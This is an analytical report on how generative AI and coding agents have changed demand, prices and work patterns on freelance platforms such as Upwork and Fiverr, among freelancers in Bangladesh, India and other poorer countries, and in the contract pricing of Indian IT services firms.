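The falling contribution of profiles is weaker evidence than it looks. Shapley values add up to predicted demand, and demand for the most exposed freelancers fell by about 7%, so the combined contribution of the four blocks had to fall by about that much. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this. Profiles also include the freelancer's occupation. If clients needed fewer translators, the word "translator" would predict fewer contracts, even if clients still chose among translators exactly as before. The rise in price's contribution is more informative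 because overall demand was falling.

Siddiq and Zhang also tested commoditization more directly by checking whether the advantage of freelancers with strong profiles shrank. In the last four quarters, the gap in demand between strong and weak profiles had narrowed by about 10% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Demand had also shifted by about 8% from expensive freelancers to cheap ones. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, this shift was only about 3% and not statistically significant.

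They shuffled the exposure scores among 102 job subcategories 2,000 times to see how easily such results could arise by chance. A price shift at least as large as the late one appeared in 12% of the shuffles, a narrowing of the profile gap at least as large as the actual one in 17%, and both in only 0.5%. A move towards cheaper freelancers is therefore plausible, but the evidence for each part of it is modest.

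The sample is also limited to people who won a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. If clients switched to cheaper freelancers who had joined since 2022, the study would record the lost contracts but not the people who won them.

### Was AI the cause?

ChatGPT appeared just as many technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic boom. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a slump that hits all freelance work equally, but not of one that hits programming harder than data entry. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found a similar problem in job postings outside the platforms. Differences in how exposed occupations already were to remote work account for the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT. Platform work is nearly all remote, so this explanation is weaker there, but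 the timing of the downturn could still distort estimates of ChatGPT's effect.

Several findings are hard to explain by a slump alone. Postings for unaffected work were growing on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied. Translation work fell most for the languages that chatbots handled best. The effect also disappeared when Liu and colleagues tested a false ChatGPT release date of November 2021, and when Teutloff and colleagues tested one of May 2022.

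The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney provide another check because they came out months earlier and threatened different workers. Hui and colleagues found that designers and illustrators lost almost exactly as much as writers later did. In a 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues also linked image generators to a 17% fall in postings, but Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on image-related work.

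AI is therefore the best explanation for the fall in writing and translation jobs. The case is weaker for coding, because a cut in technology budgets would also have reduced programming jobs relative to manual-intensive ones.

The estimated fall also depends on the comparison group. If ChatGPT also reduced demand for the comparison group's work, the estimates are too small, which is why Hui and colleagues regard theirs as a lower bound. But a client who saves money on blog posts might spend it on video editing, which would raise demand in the comparison group and make the loss to writers look larger than it was.

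Teutloff and colleagues estimated that postings for substitutable work, such as writing and translation, fell by 24% relative to postings for unaffected work. Much of that difference comes from growth in the comparison group. Postings for unaffected work rose by 17%, while those for substitutable work fell by about 11%. (They give the second figure as 7% because they subtract one percentage from the other instead of multiplying the two changes.) The comparison group included graphic designers, who were competing with image generators, but leaving them out made almost no difference to the estimate.

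Some clients may have moved their work off the platforms by hiring staff, opening an offshore centre or paying a familiar freelancer directly, rather than giving it to a chatbot. Platform data would show the same drop in postings. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research that few freelancers use several platforms and that clients do not readily swap online hiring for offline hiring. Teutloff and colleagues report that visits to their platform stayed roughly constant around ChatGPT's release. The freelancer loses the job either way, but the difference matters for India or the Philippines because work that moves to an offshore centre may stay in the country.

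These studies are also not fully independent. Two use data from Upwork, and the other three use platforms that the researchers do not name, so some may describe the same market. A change in one platform's fees or search rankings could affect several results at once. The estimates do not transfer easily to ordinary employment. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast falls of 20–50% for substitutable skills on platforms with effects of less than 1% in Denmark. The effect on an outsourcing firm with multi-year contracts probably lies between the two.

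Most of these estimates describe the effects of chatbots, because the four studies of ChatGPT's release all end by September 2023. People still had to run and fix the code that chatbots wrote then, so clients who couldn't program had good reason to keep hiring freelancers who could. Siddiq and Zhang's data extend into the period of capable coding agents, but their exposure scores come from an earlier assessment of what language models could do. Software developers score 0.053 and translators 0.8, so most programmers are classed as nearly unexposed to AI. If agents have since taken work from those programmers, the losses in translation and writing would look smaller by comparison.

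## What has changed on freelance platforms since agents could finish whole projects?

Clients are spending less on Upwork and Fiverr than they did a year ago. Small jobs are disappearing fastest, and growth in larger projects has not made up for the loss. AI accounts for part of the decline, although agents still fail at most freelance projects when asked to do the whole job. Both platforms are also losing visitors from Google.

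### How often do agents succeed at freelance projects?

The Remote Labor Index, the test of agents on freelance work described in the first section, contains 240 projects in 23 fields. They came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The average project is worth $600, three times the median, because some projects are expensive. The professionals needed more than 6,000 hours to complete them, according to *Remote Labor Index* by the research group Epoch AI. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, so half-finished work gets no credit, even if it would save the client time.

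*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives the July 2026 scores of individual models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of projects successfully, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, completed 8.3% and 16.1%. Import AI (2026) also gives 16.1% for Fable 5. American export controls interrupted that model's test after 218 of the 240 projects, and its score would have been 14.6% if it had failed the rest. The Center for AI Safety gives 15.8%, which equals 38 successes in 240, so it probably tested the missing projects later.

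Some of the improvement since 2025 came from a better setup. In July, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a spending cap of $150 per project, three times that of the other models.

At these success rates, handing a whole project to an agent is often not worthwhile. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if it fails. If the agent succeeds 15.8% of the time and each attempt costs the full $150, trying it first saves money on average only for projects worth more than about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158). If an attempt costs $10, the threshold falls to about $63, but the client still has to spend time checking the result. Clients who know which projects suit an agent will do better.

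More capable models have come out since July. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave agents some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 65% of a checklist on average. This score is not comparable with those on the Remote Labor Index, which counts only projects that a client would accept.

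Scale AI chose freelance projects for its test because each is self-contained and has a clear brief and a price. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that high scores on such tasks would not mean AI can do whole professions. This warning matters less for freelance platforms, where clients often buy self-contained projects. But the test leaves out that a real client may write a vague brief or change their mind halfway through.

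### Why are sales falling?

At its investor day, Upwork (2025) forecast that revenue would grow by 6–8% in 2026. After the first quarter, its forecast for the year was $760–790 million, and in August Upwork (2026) cut it to $730–750 million. FinancialContent's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue beat expectations and that the company forecast about $173 million for the fourth quarter. If Upwork meets that forecast, its revenue for the year will be about $746 million, roughly 5% less than in 2025.

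Fiverr similarly cut its forecast in July (Globes, *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites*, 2026), then did slightly better than the reduced forecast. The table shows the latest figures for both platforms, with changes from a year earlier. Upwork's spending per client comes from its third-quarter remarks (Upwork, 2026), and the Fiverr figures come from *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026).

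| Measure | Upwork | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $185.6m (−8%) | $90.9m (−15.8%) |
| Active clients | 763,000 in June (−4%) | 2.4m in September (−25.8%) |
| Yearly spending per active client | $5,418 (+8%) | $373 (+12.9%) |

Fiverr's total includes other services, such as software for online shops, which grew slightly. Revenue from its freelance marketplace alone fell by 24.7%.

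Upwork's management blames automation for part of the decline. It had earlier identified about 10% of client spending on the platform as more exposed to AI. In August, its chief executive, Hayden Brown, told analysts that this work was disappearing faster than expected. The new forecast assumes that automation will speed up and that the labour market will not improve, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*.

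Automation of that 10% probably doesn't explain the whole fall in spending. Total client spending in the second quarter was $36 million lower than a year earlier. Spending on AI-related work rose by about $15 million, so spending on everything else fell by about $51 million. Spending on the exposed work would have had to halve in a year to account for all of that.

Changes to Google's search results are another cause. PYMNTS reports that they are sending fewer people to Upwork, especially people who search for a service without naming a platform, which makes it harder for Upwork to win new clients. The effect had not stabilised in August, and Upwork assumes in its forecast that it will get worse. Fiverr's managers attribute their loss of buyers both to changes in search and to a decline in small, simple orders. Neither company has published a breakdown of the losses by cause.

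Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, emphasizes search: "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem." He has a reason to prefer this explanation, because Fiverr can find other ways to attract clients but can't bring back jobs that clients no longer need to hire anyone for. The two causes also overlap. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to recommend a logo designer doesn't see Fiverr's page on Google, and the chatbot may offer to draw the logo itself.

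### Which kinds of work lost ground?

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Three of its authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork.

1. They sampled about 100,000 conversations from individual consumer accounts between January 2025 and June 2026.
2. A language model read up to five of the user's opening messages in each conversation and chose the closest of Upwork's 64 categories of work, or none. After removing schoolwork, unclear cases and conversations that fitted no category, they had 36,896 left.
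3. For 63 of the categories, they divided the share of ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025 by the share of Upwork postings in the first half of 2023. A result above 1 means that ChatGPT use was heavy relative to the original freelance demand.
4. They checked whether each category's share of postings rose or fell between those two periods.

Of the 63 categories, 43 either had heavy ChatGPT use and lost share of postings or had light use and gained share. Chance alone would produce about 32. Of the other 20, six gained share despite heavy use and 14 lost share despite light use. Content writing fits the pattern well, as it makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT sample and its postings have fallen sharply.

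Chin and colleagues also compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. The table shows some of the largest changes. It also includes customer service, which gained a little share even though it is common in ChatGPT use.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Change in share of Upwork postings (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 0.18% | +2.27 |
| Video and animation | 1.02% | +1.38 |
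| Quality testing | 0.08% | +0.58 |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.52% | +0.11 |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.37% | −0.30 |
| Content writing | 14.45% | −0.57 |
| Web and mobile design | 0.15% | −0.68 |
| Web development | 0.46% | −1.98 |

ChatGPT use can't explain the changes in software work, because all the software categories are rare in the sample. The sample leaves out business accounts and probably misses most use of coding agents, so the 0.46% figure may greatly understate web development's exposure to AI.

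Software as a whole barely lost share, because web development, web and mobile design, and small scripts lost a combined 3.01 points while mobile development and quality testing gained 2.85. This may be because clients now build ordinary websites with AI and pay people to test or finish them. PYMNTS reports that some Upwork clients hire freelancers to turn AI-generated code into working websites, and others to improve machine translations. But agents can do much of the manual testing too, and Chin and colleagues did not check why testing gained share.

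A category's share of postings can grow while its number of postings falls. Quality testing rose from 8.1% to 8.7% of postings, but a 7% fall in total postings would cancel that gain. Mobile development rose from 5.5% to 7.8%, so it would take a 29% fall to cancel its gain. Chin and colleagues don't give total postings, but their comparison for content writing implies that the total fell between early 2023 and early 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Upwork's revenue fell by 8% while spending per contract rose by 9%. If client spending fell about as much as revenue, there were roughly 16% fewer contracts. If postings fell by a similar amount, clients posted fewer testing jobs than the year before, despite the larger share.

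The comparison doesn't establish cause either. Video work, for example, could gain share because companies want more videos for social media, regardless of how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI and Upwork also have a commercial interest in concluding that freelancers have a "continuing role". OpenAI would like people to see its products as a source of new work, and Upwork needs investors to believe that clients will keep hiring. That conclusion therefore needs more caution than the figures on postings.

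### Do AI projects pay better?

On Upwork, clients post either a fixed price for the whole project or an hourly rate. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were about 70% higher in AI-related postings than in others, and about 52% higher when compared with postings from the same month and category of work. Hourly rates were only 9% higher, and 1.5% higher in the same comparison. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related projects worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. AI-related projects therefore seem to be larger, with little extra pay per hour.

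AI-related postings contain only slightly more tasks than other postings, an average of 3.35 compared with 3.19, but they combine tasks in less familiar ways. A client might ask for an AI-generated video along with editing and motion graphics, or for a chatbot and help connecting it to an app. In AI-related postings, 8.4% of task pairs were combinations that had been uncommon before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings.

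These figures compare two groups of postings from the same months, so they don't show that projects have grown. A posted budget is also only an offer, and the freelancer may receive a different amount. The comparison group probably includes a lot of work that freelancers do with AI, because a language model classed a posting as AI-related based on whether the client asked for AI skills or tools, or wanted someone to improve AI output. In an Upwork survey reported by PYMNTS, nearly half of freelancers said their latest project involved AI, but only 16% of postings mentioned it. Clients who mention AI may also be larger or more ambitious companies.

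Upwork's annual Future Workforce Index (2026) reports that freelancers doing AI work on the platform earn 34% more per hour than those who don't use AI. Since the difference in posted rates is only 1.5%, most of this premium probably comes from the fields in which people use AI or from the experience of those who use it, though earnings and posted rates are not quite the same thing.

The Index is more useful for comparing kinds of AI work. Contracts for AI-generated media and other creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings from this work grew by about 65%, but a freelancer needed more contracts to earn the same amount. In professional services where experts use AI in an established field, the volume of work rose by 72% and earnings by 22%. These figures fit the idea that simple AI work gets cheaper as more people learn to do it.

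The Index also includes a survey of 2,400 skilled US workers, in which the share who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year. If that is accurate, more Americans are looking for freelance work while spending on Upwork falls. The survey did not cover freelancers in other countries.

### Are clients doing small jobs themselves or buying larger ones?

Small jobs are the easiest for clients to do themselves with AI. For a $50 job, writing a posting, reading bids and explaining the work can take longer than getting a usable answer from a chatbot. The client may also accept a rougher result than the judges of the Remote Labor Index would, and doesn't need an agent that can finish a professional project unaided. People already use ChatGPT for work outside their own field. In an earlier OpenAI report cited by Chin and colleagues, 43.5% of the work messages that involved tasks typical of a particular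 occupation came from users in a different occupation.

The platforms emphasise that their remaining clients are spending more. At Fiverr, average yearly spending per buyer rose from about $330 to $373, while the number of buyers fell by about a quarter and total spending over the year fell by about 16%. The departure of small buyers could account for the whole increase in the average. If the lost buyers had each spent about $210 a year, the average would have risen by just as much without the remaining buyers spending more.

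Upwork's figures are harder to explain this way. In the year to June, the number of active clients fell by 4% and spending per client rose by 5%, so total spending hardly changed. Either the remaining clients spent more, or larger clients replaced smaller ones.

Some types of large projects are growing in absolute terms. Upwork reports 7% more contracts of at least $100,000 in the third quarter. At Fiverr, projects of $1,000 or more grew by around 15% in its two strongest categories, programming and design, according to Edgeman. But projects of that size across all categories make up only 16% of the value of Fiverr's completed orders. Even if they had grown by 15% in every category, total spending would have risen by only about 2%.

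Upwork reported 22% growth in spending on AI-related work in the second quarter and 55% growth in spending on freelancers with AI skills in the third. The two figures aren't evidence of a sudden acceleration in AI work, because freelancers with AI skills may also do other work.

Both changes are therefore happening, but so far the platforms have lost more from small jobs than they have gained from large ones. The model in the second section predicts this result when clients don't order much more as prices fall. But lower traffic from Google would also reduce small orders, because new clients often start with a small job. The best evidence would come from long-standing clients, who don't need Google to find the platform. If they are ordering fewer small jobs too, AI is the more likely cause.

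Agents may also become clients. In August, Upwork opened a connection that lets agents search for freelancers and draft job postings. Spending on work that started this way more than doubled between September and October, but Upwork gave no dollar amount.

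## How are freelancers in poorer countries affected?

Most people who sell their work on freelance platforms live in poorer countries, so much of the fall in demand affects them. They also face far more competition for each job than before ChatGPT's release. They may take some work from freelancers in rich countries because they charge less. But newcomers need small, simple jobs to build a reputation, and clients can increasingly do those jobs with AI. It is hard to tell which of these two effects is larger, because published data show much more about who applies for work in each country than about who gets it.

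### Where freelancers live and what they earn

South Asia is the largest supplier of online freelance labour. The Online Labour Index, a project of the International Labour Organization and Oxford University, counts worker profiles on the main platforms. According to the Online Labour Observatory's *Exploring new facets of global online freelancing with the Online Labour Index 2020*, India's share of these profiles rose from 25% in 2017 to 33% in 2021, and Bangladesh's from 10% to 15%. Some profiles are inactive, and one person may have several.

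*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers applicants for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. India's share of the applicants fell from 36.5% before ChatGPT's release to 30.4% afterwards, and Pakistan's fell from 13.2% to about 11.3%. But the total number of applicants rose by 46%, so the number of Indian applicants still rose by about a fifth.

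Freelancers also do different kinds of work in different countries. *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (Natarajan, Barua and colleagues, 2025) finds that Indian freelancers tend to work in software and Indonesians in creative and multimedia jobs. Women tend to work in writing, translation, teaching and clerical jobs. They made up 39.5% of freelancers on a platform the World Bank examined in July 2023, with the lowest share in South Asia and a large presence in the Philippines. If Filipino women tend to do the same kinds of work as women elsewhere, chatbots probably threatened their jobs before those of Indian programmers.

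Platform income can be substantial by local standards. Liu and colleagues put the average for active earners on their platform at $493 a month, close to GDP per head in developing economies. Foreign clients also pay better than local ones. An Indonesian freelancer told Natarajan and colleagues that a job worth $200–300 to a domestic client might bring $600–900 from an international one. At those rates, a freelancer who had to replace foreign work with the same amount of local work could lose two-thirds of their income. Broader comparisons are scarce. The World Bank could compare online freelancers with people in similar local occupations in only eight countries, including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the Philippines but not Kenya.

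### The adoption bind in Bangladesh

Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Eleven worked in design and media, nine in software, and nine in marketing and writing, and one did small website tasks. Twenty-five were students, and 18 supported their families fully or in part. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, including 13 who used it themselves.

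Eleven of those 16 expected the damage to fall on others, such as beginners, people who do only basic tasks, or freelancers in other fields. One web developer thought AI had been very bad for designers and writers but that demand for websites was still high. These freelancers saw using AI and keeping their skills up to date as a way to protect themselves.

Hasan argues that this safety may not last because of an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the price of the work falls. For example, a designer who spends three hours on a $15 logo earns $5 an hour. If AI cuts the time to one hour, the first designers to use it earn $15 an hour. If other designers then adopt it and the price drops to $5, those using AI earn $5 an hour again but need three times as many orders to fill the day, while a designer who refuses to use it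 earns $1.67 an hour.

Clients can push prices down without using AI. A freelancer who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing told Hasan that clients justified lower offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." Another said local freelancers used to have an informal rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but logos now sold for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design templates and AI.

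These accounts show how the bind could work, but not how common it is. Only three people described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Hasan recruited participants through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, so the counts do not represent Bangladeshi freelancers in general. Participants also needed an active profile, at least three completed projects and more than $300 in past earnings. This excluded the two groups most likely to have suffered: people who had given up freelancing and newcomers who never found enough work.

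Hasan proposes using platform data to test whether prices for the same kind of task fall over time and whether new accounts win a smaller share of jobs. Galdin and Silbert report something close to the first measure. The average winning bid in their sample fell from $113 to $108 after ChatGPT's release, but the drop is small and the jobs themselves may have changed.

### From producing work to checking it

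When clients produce a first draft with AI, they may still pay someone to fix it. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that this work gradually deskills freelancers. Someone who used to write articles and now corrects a chatbot's drafts gets less practice at writing. Employees can learn from colleagues or company training, but freelancers learn mostly through paid jobs. Rajpal also expects the correction work to disappear as AI improves, which would leave freelancers without their old skills or any new ones.

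Translation provides a precedent. Before ChatGPT, translators were already correcting machine translations, and clients paid less for this than for translating from scratch, even though it can be harder because mistakes may be difficult to spot in fluent sentences. Translators at least had professional associations that published guidance on rates, but most online freelancers have no such association.

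The argument is plausible, but Rajpal does not measure any loss of skill. Rajpal's paper is a workshop position paper, and its claim that clients pay less for checking rests partly on unpublished interviews. It does not report how many freelancers took part, where they lived or how much their pay fell.

Software may also differ from translation. One developer Hasan interviewed said clients often build 60–70% of a project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. If so, experienced programmers might keep well-paid work while beginners lose the simpler projects they would have learned from. Keeping up also takes time. In *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), a survey Rajpal also worked on, freelancers reported spending more than a quarter of their working time on AI.

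### Can freelancers move to better work?

Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, studied how Upwork freelancers changed their bidding after ChatGPT's release. An early version, described in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, covered 312,143 freelancers. Those already on the platform made 51–62% fewer bids than expected, although total contracts and earnings held steady. Meanwhile, newcomers were arriving, and the number of bidders in software and data analysis rose sharply, especially from abroad, perhaps because AI helped people who lacked fluent English or formal training.

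The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, finds that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and towards higher-value contracts. In a less encouraging 2025 draft, Yiu and colleagues report that freelancers changed fields or left the platform where demand fell, but bid for lower-value jobs where competition increased. The results do not necessarily conflict. The published version compares more exposed freelancers with less exposed ones, so it can show a relative move towards higher-value contracts even if many freelancers moved towards lower-value ones. Freelancers who bid for higher-value contracts also may not win them.

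Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to change fields or move upmarket. A legal translator's reviews do little to help them win web development work, so changing fields means giving up part of their reputation. In a 2024 presentation, Yiu and colleagues reported that skilled and experienced freelancers were more likely to adopt AI within their existing field.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that successful freelancers led the move into programming, but the two studies measure skill differently. Yiu and colleagues use the skill level that clients required for a freelancer's earlier jobs, whereas Liu and colleagues use ratings and past earnings. Someone with perfect ratings for simple jobs would rank low by Yiu's measure and high by Liu's. Such a freelancer has a good reason to move, and may have the ability and savings to do it. A beginner without earnings has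 much less money to live on while learning a new trade.

### Can low prices make up for lost work?

Clients have traditionally been willing to pay more for freelancers with strong profiles. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in an index of workers' characteristics had the same effect on demand as a 38% change in pay. If clients now care more about price and less about credentials, as Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest, a little-known freelancer in Dhaka needs a smaller discount to win a job over a well-known one in Toronto.

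AI may have strengthened this effect by making freelancers' proposals less informative. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Clients valued tailored proposals much less once anyone could generate them. In a simulated market where proposals carry no information, the most able fifth of freelancers won 19% fewer jobs, the least able fifth won 14% more, and average pay fell by 5%. Cheaper freelancers get more work in this simulation, but at lower pay.

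Freelancers in low-wage countries could win a larger share of the market and still earn less if the market shrinks. Suppose they have 60% of a market that shrinks by 20%. They would then need 75% of what remains to earn the same total. On the platform Liu and colleagues studied, 92% of freelancers live in developing economies. If they also receive 92% of the earnings, winning all the remaining work would offset a decline of only 8%, but the relative fall in the value of contracts in exposed fields was 27%. Freelancers in poorer countries have more room to gain share on platforms where more freelancers live in rich countries.

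Low prices also do little for newcomers if clients don't look at their applications. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of success fell by 55%. People who had never won a job on the platform sent 21% of applications, up from 13%. According to Stanton and Thomas, clients considered only about 18 applicants before hiring. If that still holds, an average applicant's chance of being considered has dropped from about 60% to below 30%.

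Reviews could help a newcomer stand out, but three-quarters of the freelancers whom Liu and colleagues followed had none. Getting a first review usually means winning a small job from a client willing to take a risk. An opinion article in Bangladesh's Financial Express, *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*, cites an analysis in which entry-level projects fell from 15% of Upwork postings to under 9%. The figure is second-hand, and the fall may reflect clients asking for more experience for the same work. If the figure is roughly right, the loss matters most in poorer countries, where inexperienced workers already have particular difficulty finding jobs (Wu, 2026).

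Data on contracts by country could show which effect is stronger:

| Measure | If clients switch to cheaper freelancers | If entry jobs disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Low-wage countries' share of contracts | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Newcomers' share of contracts in those countries | Stays level or rises | Falls |
| Price of a comparable job | Falls | Changes little |
| Number of small jobs | Changes little | Falls |

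Both could happen at once, so researchers would need to track prices and newcomers separately within each country. They would also need to compare work that AI can do with work that it can't, because exchange rates and local unemployment affect how many people seek work online too.

The platforms hold much of this information. Galdin and Silbert had each applicant's country, work history and hiring result, but the country figures they published cover only applicants. Siddiq and Zhang also have data on countries and contracts, but their sample includes no recent newcomers. For south-eastern Europe, Gigmetar's *Gig Workers in the Region* tracks freelancers' numbers, incomes and occupations. Similar tracking in South Asia and Africa would help fill the gap.

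The existing country studies are less conclusive. Natarajan and colleagues compared demand in India and Indonesia before and after generative AI tools came out, and found a weak, statistically insignificant effect. For Kenya, *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) surveyed 52 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them in the first seven months of 2024. Its estimates of AI's effect on freelance occupations come mainly from a model of the tasks those occupations involve, not from contracts Kenyans won or lost.

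### Is AI training work a replacement?

AI companies also create work by paying people to label data, write example answers and grade the output of their models. A People Matters article on Filipino freelancers reports that demand for data annotation is growing while translators are under pressure to cut their prices. It also reports that freelancers with in-demand AI skills earn up to 22% more than those in traditional fields. But the higher-earning group includes chatbot developers and prompt engineers, so the figure is a poor guide to what data labellers earn.

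India may get a smaller share of AI training work than of freelancing in general. It had a third of online freelancers in 2021. The payroll company Deel estimates that India has 7.2% of the world's AI trainers, behind the United States but ahead of the Philippines and Canada, according to Ommcom News' *India Ranks 3rd In Global Cross-Border Employment* (2026). Deel's customers are companies that hire abroad, so its figures may miss people who label data through crowdwork platforms.

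A count of trainers also doesn't show how steady the work is. An AI company may need thousands of people for one project and none of them for the next. As models improve, companies are likely to need more specialists to judge difficult answers and fewer people for simple labelling. That change could benefit a doctor or an experienced programmer, but probably not a data-entry clerk who has lost work to AI.

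## How is AI changing what Indian IT firms can charge?

Clients expect Indian IT firms to pass on some of the time AI saves as lower prices, and the firms are doing so when contracts come up for renewal. Many contracts run for years, so the cuts reduce revenue gradually. Most of the largest firms are still growing slowly, while some mid-sized rivals are growing many times faster.

### Who keeps the gain when work gets faster?

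A supplier that bills by the hour loses revenue when its staff work faster. In a hypothetical contract to maintain a retailer's software, the team resolves 8,000 tickets a year at five hours each, and the client pays $20 an hour, or $800,000 a year. Staff cost the supplier $13 an hour and overheads are $120,000, which leaves a profit of $160,000. Coding agents then reduce the average time per ticket to three hours and cost the supplier $40,000 a year.

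Under time-and-materials billing, revenue falls by $320,000 but staff costs fall by only $208,000, so the supplier loses almost all its profit. Under outcome-based pricing at $100 per resolved ticket, the client pays as much as before and the supplier keeps the whole gain. The last two columns show a contract that splits the net saving equally and one that cuts the price per ticket by a quarter.

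| Thousands of dollars a year | Before agents | Hourly billing | $100 per ticket | Saving split equally | $75 per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | 800 | 480 | 800 | 716 | 600 |
| Staff | 520 | 312 | 312 | 312 | 312 |
| Overheads | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Agents | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Supplier's profit | 160 | 8 | 328 | 244 | 128 |

(The supplier saves this much only if it finds other paid work for the spare staff or stops employing them.)

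Outcome-based pricing therefore protects the supplier only until the client renegotiates. In this example, the supplier is better off than before as long as the price falls by less than 21%. To keep the same profit after a 25% cut, it would need agents that save 46% of the hours instead of 40%.

Charging per ticket also exposes the supplier to more risk. If each ticket took seven hours without agents, a client on hourly billing would pay $1.12 million. At $100 per ticket, the client would still pay $800,000 and the supplier would lose $48,000.

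A supplier's revenue also depends on which outcome the client pays for. In July, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) told analysts about a retailer where 70 AI agents help run IT operations and incidents have fallen by 80% (TCS, *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). A supplier that charged per incident would have lost 80% of its fee as incidents fell. A fixed fee for keeping the systems running would avoid that problem.

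### What terms are clients getting?

Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized firm Persistent Systems, told Reuters that the firm's clients were asking for the same work at 25–30% less, with faster delivery (*AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

Clients don't necessarily get cuts that large. TCS told analysts that it mostly passes on productivity gains of 10–15% at renewal. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, estimated that a $100 million deal would now be worth about $80 million, according to FY26 earnings-call quotes compiled by Kashish, who writes for a newsletter from the Indian brokerage Zerodha. HCLTech also walked away from deals worth at least $1 billion because they made no business sense, so some rivals may be accepting worse terms.

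A price cut at renewal lowers revenue gradually. If contracts last five years and a fifth of them come up each year, a 10–15% cut lowers revenue from existing work by 2–3% a year, which happens to match the yearly loss that HCLTech expects AI to cause across its own business. With three-year contracts, the same cut would lower it by 3–5% a year. Executives told Reuters that uncertainty about AI is making contracts shorter, which will speed up the price cuts.

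They also said they were losing some work entirely because clients use AI to do it in-house, but gave no figures for this insourcing.

Infosys seems to contradict this. On its *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) in July, finance chief Jayesh Sanghrajka told analysts that prices were still rising, although less than planned because clients wanted AI savings and competition had increased. He also reported weak volumes. If price here means revenue per hour of work, it can rise while clients pay less for each job. In the last column of the table, for example, the client's bill falls by a quarter, but revenue per hour rises from $20 to $25.

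Outcome measures are also becoming more common in contracts. TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told Reuters that they now apply to about 80% of contracts in the segment that handles clients' finance, human resources and other business services. An unnamed source said the share had doubled since late 2023, so about 40% of these contracts already had them before capable coding agents existed. The figure doesn't cover software development, where results are harder to count than processed invoices.

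Reuters also learned the terms of two deals from people familiar with them. Cognizant, an American firm with most of its staff in India, agreed in February 2026 to split AI-related cost savings with Daimler Truck. Under a 2025 contract with the German utility E.ON, HCLTech receives no payment in the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and other business results. HCLTech therefore has to cover the first year's staff costs itself and could lose money if the gains don't appear.

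Tech Mahindra proposes to charge by the "service token", a unit of work such as one step in paying a client's suppliers. The unit stays the same whether a person or an AI agent does the work, so the client can see how the price changes as agents take over the work. Kashish notes that Tech Mahindra has not yet named a client that has signed such a contract.

### Is revenue falling?

Nasscom estimates that the Indian IT industry's revenue grew by about 6% in FY26. TCS's revenue fell slightly in dollars that year, to about $30 billion. The industry total also includes mid-sized firms, global capability centres (GCCs) and sales within India, so it can grow even when revenue at TCS, the largest exporter, doesn't.

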